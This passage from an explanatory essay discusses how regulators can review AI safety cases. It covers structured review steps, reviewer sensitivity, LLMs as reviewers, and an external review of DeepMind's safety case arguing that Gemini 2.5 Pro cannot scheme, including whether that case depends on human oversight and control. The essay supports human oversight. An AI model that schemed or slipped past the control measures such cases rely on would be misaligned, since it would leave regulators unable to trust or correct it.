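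Longer education seems to help, although the evidence is only correlational. Väth and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who had taken science courses, or who scored higher on scientific literacy, were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. The people who took science courses may have chosen them because they already reasoned well about science. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI followed less of the wrong advice, but they still followed a good deal of it. A general technical background may therefore reduce the effect without removing it.

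Practice with feedback might reduce the effect more than a lecture would. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that inexperienced teams start with a small case that another team has already reviewed, then compare their results with that team's. An agency could prepare several such cases and plant flaws in only some of them, so that officials don't learn to expect one every time. The flaws should also differ from case to case, because a reviewer who has learned to ask about symbolic links may not notice that a company tested last year's model.

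### A structured review, step by step

A reviewer who follows a written procedure doesn't have to remember her training at the right moment. Most structured review methods include some version of the steps below, applied here to the coding assistant.

The reviewer first states the claim in a form that could be false: version 2.1 of the assistant, on desktop computers, changes an outside file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. Before reading the company's argument, she also writes down what evidence she would need to believe it. She might want tests on projects like those of real customers, a log that catches every change, and enough sessions to test such a low rate. Because she makes this list first, the company's order and emphasis can't influence it. If the company claims only that the assistant is "built to a high standard of safety", she can return the case at this point.

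She then checks each inference by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is accurate. An official who has never heard of symbolic links can still ask the company to list how its test sessions differ from customers' sessions.

She records each doubt as a defeater specific enough for the company to know what to test. A paragraph on the assistant's 128 subnetworks neither supports the claim nor casts doubt on it, so she wouldn't put it on any of her lists. If she bases her verdict on those lists, she has fewer neutral items to average with the important ones, which should reduce dilution.

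Finally, she writes a counter-case, the best argument she can make that the claim is false. She might argue that a third of sessions involve links, that nobody has tested the assistant on projects with links, and that even one failure in every 2,000 of these sessions would put the overall rate above the limit. A counter-case takes more work than a list of objections, but to write one she has to show how a doubt affects the decision.

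#### The order of the steps

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Tim Kelly's staged review method, in which the reviewer first finds the claims and traces them to their evidence. Next she looks for structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims with no support. She then checks that the argument is complete and clear enough to understand. Only in the fourth stage does she ask whether the premises together are enough to establish the conclusion.

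The order is logical, since a reviewer has to find an argument before she can criticise it. But each stage is harder than the last, and the first three mostly concern comprehension and form. A reviewer who runs out of time will therefore miss the most important question, which comes in the fourth. She could reduce this risk by taking one important inference through all four stages before reviewing the rest of the document.

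Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants developers to challenge a safety case's argument themselves while they write it. His method has six stages. The developer drafts one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, decides how to address them, and does so before drafting the next level. An independent review follows, and the developer then keeps the case up to date. Hawkins intends the method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't.

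Hawkins's method also limits padding by requiring everything in the main risk argument to have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Reasons to trust the evidence, such as the reliability of a testing tool, go into separate "confidence arguments" linked to the points they support. For the coding assistant, the check that blocks changes outside the project belongs in the risk argument, an account of how the company validated its log belongs in a confidence argument, and the subnetworks belong in neither. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump but does not test whether reviewers judge the resulting cases more accurately.

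#### Finding faults in sound cases

A procedure built around finding fault could also make reviewers reject too much. Suppose reviewers without a procedure reject 80% of flawed cases and 20% of sound ones, as in the earlier example. With the procedure, they reject 90% of flawed cases and 35% of sound ones. They catch half of the flawed cases they used to miss, but

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.35) = 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67,

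which is practically the same as the 1.68 they had before. The procedure has made them stricter without making them better at telling the cases apart. A regulator might still want this if approving a dangerous system costs far more than delaying a safe one, but it could get the same result by setting a higher standard.

Structured review could raise sensitivity if reviewers also had to say which defeaters matter. Any argument about a complicated system's future behaviour leaves some doubts, so the number of defeaters is a poor guide to how weak the argument is. Similarly, Greenwell and colleagues' list of 33 fallacies, when used as a checklist, helps reviewers find and name a fault but not judge how much that fault matters to the conclusion.

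### What structure added to the DeepMind review

Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first read it without a set procedure, then spent about four person-months on a structured review, so their report gives some idea of what the extra work added to a first reading.

In the first reading, each member noted doubts and judged whether the case was complete. Their combined notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed in the structured review, and members saw straight away that the case was incomplete. Their first reading was unusual, however, because they had spent the previous week studying the methods they were about to use and had backgrounds in safety assurance, machine learning or AI evaluation.

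Reading separately may explain much of this early success. If one reader has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and six readers notice flaws independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.70⁶ ≈ 0.88.

Having several people review a safety case helps only if their judgments are independent. If six reviewers all accept the same piece of jargon as an explanation, they are no better than one. An agency might therefore gain more from adding a reviewer with a different background than from adding another with the same training.

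The structured steps mostly made the review more thorough. Members checked the sources behind important premises, looked for counterexamples, and graded how strongly the test results supported each claim. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards finding it safe.

One of these checks, looking up a reference to see whether it contains the evidence described, matters particularly for presentation and requires no expertise in machine learning. DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labels the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. A reader who saw only the label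 could easily assume that the evidence existed.

The reviewers then offered two counterexamples to the premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss is below that threshold, so it doesn't qualify on money alone.

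Two members weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely each set of test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They thought exact numbers would be too subjective, so they used five verbal grades. The results moderately supported DeepMind's narrower claims about the tasks it had tested, but only weakly supported the broader claims about the model in actual use. The members found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful.

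The team also wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind's tests couldn't justify its claim, that the case relied too much on human oversight, and that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation and its processes. The third objection is hard to find by checking the document line by line, because it concerns something the document never discusses.

The six-week structured review also caused the team to leave a few significant points undeveloped, which members noticed when they returned to their first notes. One was that the case treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. Another was that the text describes its argument as one from inability, but the argument relies partly on human oversight, which would make it an argument about control. The team says it might have developed these points with more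 time. Dividing the work by topic may also have left no one responsible for them, so a team should return to its first notes well before the review ends.

Some of the objections concerned form. The team found many departures from Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE), a notation similar to GSN. A few of these departures, such as undefined terms, made the argument impossible to judge. But a reviewer who counts departures from a preferred notation may penalise a sound argument for its format, and that is also a presentation effect.

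The comparison between the two readings has serious limits. A single team did both readings of a single document, and nobody knows how many flaws the document contains. Robin Bloomfield, a member of the team, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method it used. The team judged the document by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, although it couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document for that purpose or published it as research. Because the team read only one version of the document, the review can't show whether structure reduces the influence of presentation.

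Still, it suggests that a regulator could review cases in two stages. The team says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case quickly, on grounds it found very early, and asked for the missing information. A regulator could have several people read each case independently for a day or two, return any case with an obvious gap, and reserve the four person-months of review for cases it might approve.

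### Testing the person who decides

Reviewers may understand a safety case well while the official who signs the approval doesn't. Several proposals in 2026 addressed this gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement. Like a small safety case, the statement makes a main claim, that the decision-maker understands enough to make this particular decision, and must support it with evidence.

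The evidence is a demonstrated ability to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. For the coding assistant, an examiner could ask questions such as these.

| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Reason | Which steps lead from 60,000 clean test sessions to the claimed limit? |
| Explain | In your own words, why should the log reassure a customer? |
| Predict | What would change if half of customers' sessions involved links, instead of a third? |
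| Challenge | How could the log be accurate and still mislead you? |
| Revise | If the company can't run more tests, how should it change the claim? |

For the question about prediction, the limit for sessions with links would tighten from about 1 failure in 5,000 to about 1 in 6,700, on the earlier assumptions. An official doesn't need to calculate this, but she should know that the claim would become harder to meet. For the last question, she could suggest excluding projects with links from the scope.

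The official has to show these abilities for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the choice of that decision over its alternatives. Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a condition for the others. For example, an official might fully understand the decision whether to approve version 2.1 but never consider approving a version that refuses to open projects with links.

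A reviewer can rely on someone else's understanding of part of the case, as long as she says so and explains why her trust is justified. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. For example, she can note that her decision doesn't depend on knowing how the 128 subnetworks divide their work. It does depend on whether the log records changes made through a link, so if she isn't sure, she must find out, give a good reason to trust someone who knows, or postpone the decision.

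This record could help the official deal with padding, because it makes her ask whether each confusing passage matters. But the rule about trust could let presentation effects back in. If she trusts the company's engineers because their document reads like the work of careful people, her trust is based on the document's style. A better reason would be that an independent tester had opened files through a link and found that the log recorded every change.

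The proposal also includes tests that make it harder to accept a polished document passively. The decision-maker might have to turn part of a formal argument into a narrative, which resembles the writing task in Study 3B, or defend the case without help from AI. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company choosing an AI coding agent and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that using the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument, and that suitable tests could plausibly be written. But they did not give the tests to anyone, so nobody knows how well the tests measure understanding or whether passing them leads to better decisions.

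Marking the answers takes a qualified examiner, and an agency that has one could ask that person to review the safety case instead. The examiner should also choose the questions, because a company that knew them in advance could coach the official, and her answers would then prove little. A new question about a changed version of the system would be harder to rehearse for than ten standard ones.

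### Language models as reviewers

An agency short of experts may ask a language model to review safety cases. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

The researchers converted the GSN diagrams into structured text and asked each model to apply the four stages of Kelly's method separately. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. The models also rated the cases from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely flawed).

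Every model's average rating was middling, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models didn't agree about which cases deserved the better ratings. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. It is unstable with only four cases, but an agency that had relied on one of these models could easily have got a different verdict from another.

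The models could produce useful comments. One case, for an infusion pump, included the claim that the designers had mitigated the risk of overdose, but no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. A reader can see this error from the structure of the argument alone. The missing symbolic links are harder to find because the claim about the coding assistant does have evidence under it, but that evidence is incomplete.

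All the models sometimes hallucinated, for example by referring to nonexistent parts of a safety case. They also sometimes missed duplicate labels when asked to list them all. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

Models seemed to review cases much better when a step-by-step prompt told them to identify each issue, describe it and suggest a solution. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), average informativeness scores ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 without these instructions and from 1.10 to 2.05 with them. One researcher gave all the scores, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. A review with a separate entry for each issue and solution looks more informative than a loose paragraph, so presentation may have partly influenced that researcher's scores. The researchers had no full list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't count how many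 real flaws the models found or how many false ones they invented.

This experiment didn't test whether AI reviewers prefer long or authoritative documents, because it never varied the style of a case. There is some reason for concern, since the AI safety judges mentioned earlier sometimes changed their verdicts when only the wording of their instructions changed. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that language models could learn from their training data that people like jargon, and then use it by default. A model that has learned to write that way may also rate documents with jargon more highly, but this is a guess.

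An agency could test this more easily with a model than with a person, because a model can review the padded version of a safety case and then the plain version with no memory of the first. A human reviewer would already know the argument the second time. The same model may answer differently from one run to the next, so the agency could run each version 20 times and compare the verdicts. The test should include both sound and flawed cases, as in an experiment with people.

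If the model passes, an official should still write her own list of defeaters before reading the model's. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that people form their own judgements before seeing anyone else's, and the same reasoning applies to a model's list. She should also write her own explanation of why the system is safe. In Study 3B, people saw the gaps in an explanation after trying to write one themselves, and an official who has a model write the explanation may never notice them.
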